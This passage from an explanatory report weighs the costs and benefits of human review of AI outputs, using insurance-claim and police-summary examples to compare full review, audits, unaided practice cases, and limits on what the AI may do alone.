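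Measuring accuracy misses unfairness that doesn't produce a wrong answer. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, give the example of AI-written police text that calls one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" where it would call another's "distressed". Someone has to read a sample of the text to find this, and do so again when the model changes.

### Early warning and staff skill

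Reviewers who see every case may be the first to notice that an AI has started to fail. Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims a week and a faulty update raises the AI's error rate from 1% to 6%. The 50 extra errors cost €10,000 a week. Checking every claim costs €3,000 a week, while auditing 100 claims for ten minutes each costs €1,000. If checking every claim revealed the fault a week sooner than the audit, it would save €10,000. That saving alone would justify the extra €2,000 a week only if such faults occurred at least once every five weeks or so.

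The audit would probably catch the fault soon enough. Auditors would find four or more errors in about six in seven weeks when the fault is present, and in about one in fifty normal weeks. Where a single week of extra errors could kill people, the organisation should audit daily or keep human review until an update has proved reliable.

Keeping staff able to take over if the AI breaks down is a weaker reason for review than it appears, because checking answers is different practice from working them out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears away the skills that good oversight needs. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators of an automated system get less practice and so are least prepared when they are most needed.

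Some evidence from medicine suggests that people can lose skill at a task after they start using AI for it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

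Neither audits nor appeals keep the whole staff in practice. Having staff decide some cases without the AI would work better. If claims staff did this for 5% of claims at ten minutes each, it would cost 50 cents per claim received, plus about 20 cents in extra errors with the original AI. The insurer could treat this as a training cost and set a minimum number of unaided cases per person. It would also learn how well staff perform without the AI, which the net-gain calculation requires.

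### Rare disasters

A test of a few thousand cases can easily miss an error that happens once in a million but costs millions of euros. Suppose a certain kind of mistake would cost the insurer €5 million and reviewers would catch half of such mistakes. A €3 check would pay for itself by catching these mistakes alone if they occurred in more than 1.2 in a million claims. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the insurer would need to audit about 2.5 million claims without finding one such mistake. At 50,000 claims a year, that means auditing every claim for 50 years.

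The insurer can't price the risk precisely, and the assumed catch rate is also a guess, because a reviewer who has approved thousands of ordinary claims may not recognise a disaster. Audits and appeals come too late to prevent one.

Limits on what the AI may do alone, such as Utah's list of permitted drugs, are a better answer. If one claim in a thousand is for more than €50,000, reviewing each of those for an hour costs an average of 6 cents per claim received. The insurer can also cap the total that the AI pays out in a day, which protects it against a burst of small wrong payments. These limits work only for dangers that someone has thought of, so there is still a case for having a person who can stop the system, as Article 14 requires.

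### Whether review of general-purpose AI can be cheap

Relins and Birks, who study policing, argue that human review makes sense for narrow AI but not for much of the work that police forces want from general-purpose models. A narrow tool might give the probability that two faces match. An officer can weigh that score against facts the tool doesn't have, such as where the suspect was that night, without redoing the tool's work. A general-purpose model might summarise a case file or write a risk assessment, which is the officer's own job. They argue that the force can't have both speed and oversight here, because the officer can't find a mistake without already knowing the right analysis or working it out. If the officer already knows it, the AI was unnecessary, and if the officer has to work it out, the AI has saved no time.

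The argument fails where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Checking was easier for the reporter at Bergens Tidende and the doctors reviewing hospital records, and probably for the experts grading the long professional tasks in GDPval.

Easy checks can also miss important faults, because a test covers only what its author thought to look for. Software developers can run automatic tests on AI-written code in seconds, but Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

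The claim is strongest for omissions. Suppose an AI summarises a 100-page police file in 20 statements, each with a page reference. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each reference can check them all in 10 minutes. This will catch a statement that the file contradicts, but not an earlier threat that the summary leaves out. Finding the threat requires reading the whole file, which takes more than three hours at two minutes a page.

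A police force could check every reference and have officers read the whole file for one summary in twenty. That would take an average of 20 minutes per summary and show how often the AI leaves out something important, but it would not correct omissions in the other nineteen. A low omission rate may be good enough for background reading, but someone should read the file before deciding whether to protect a child, even though the AI will then save little time.

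The two uses can be hard to keep apart. Relins and Birks point out that an incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. A force that checks some summaries lightly should mark those summaries so that supervisors know to open the file before acting.
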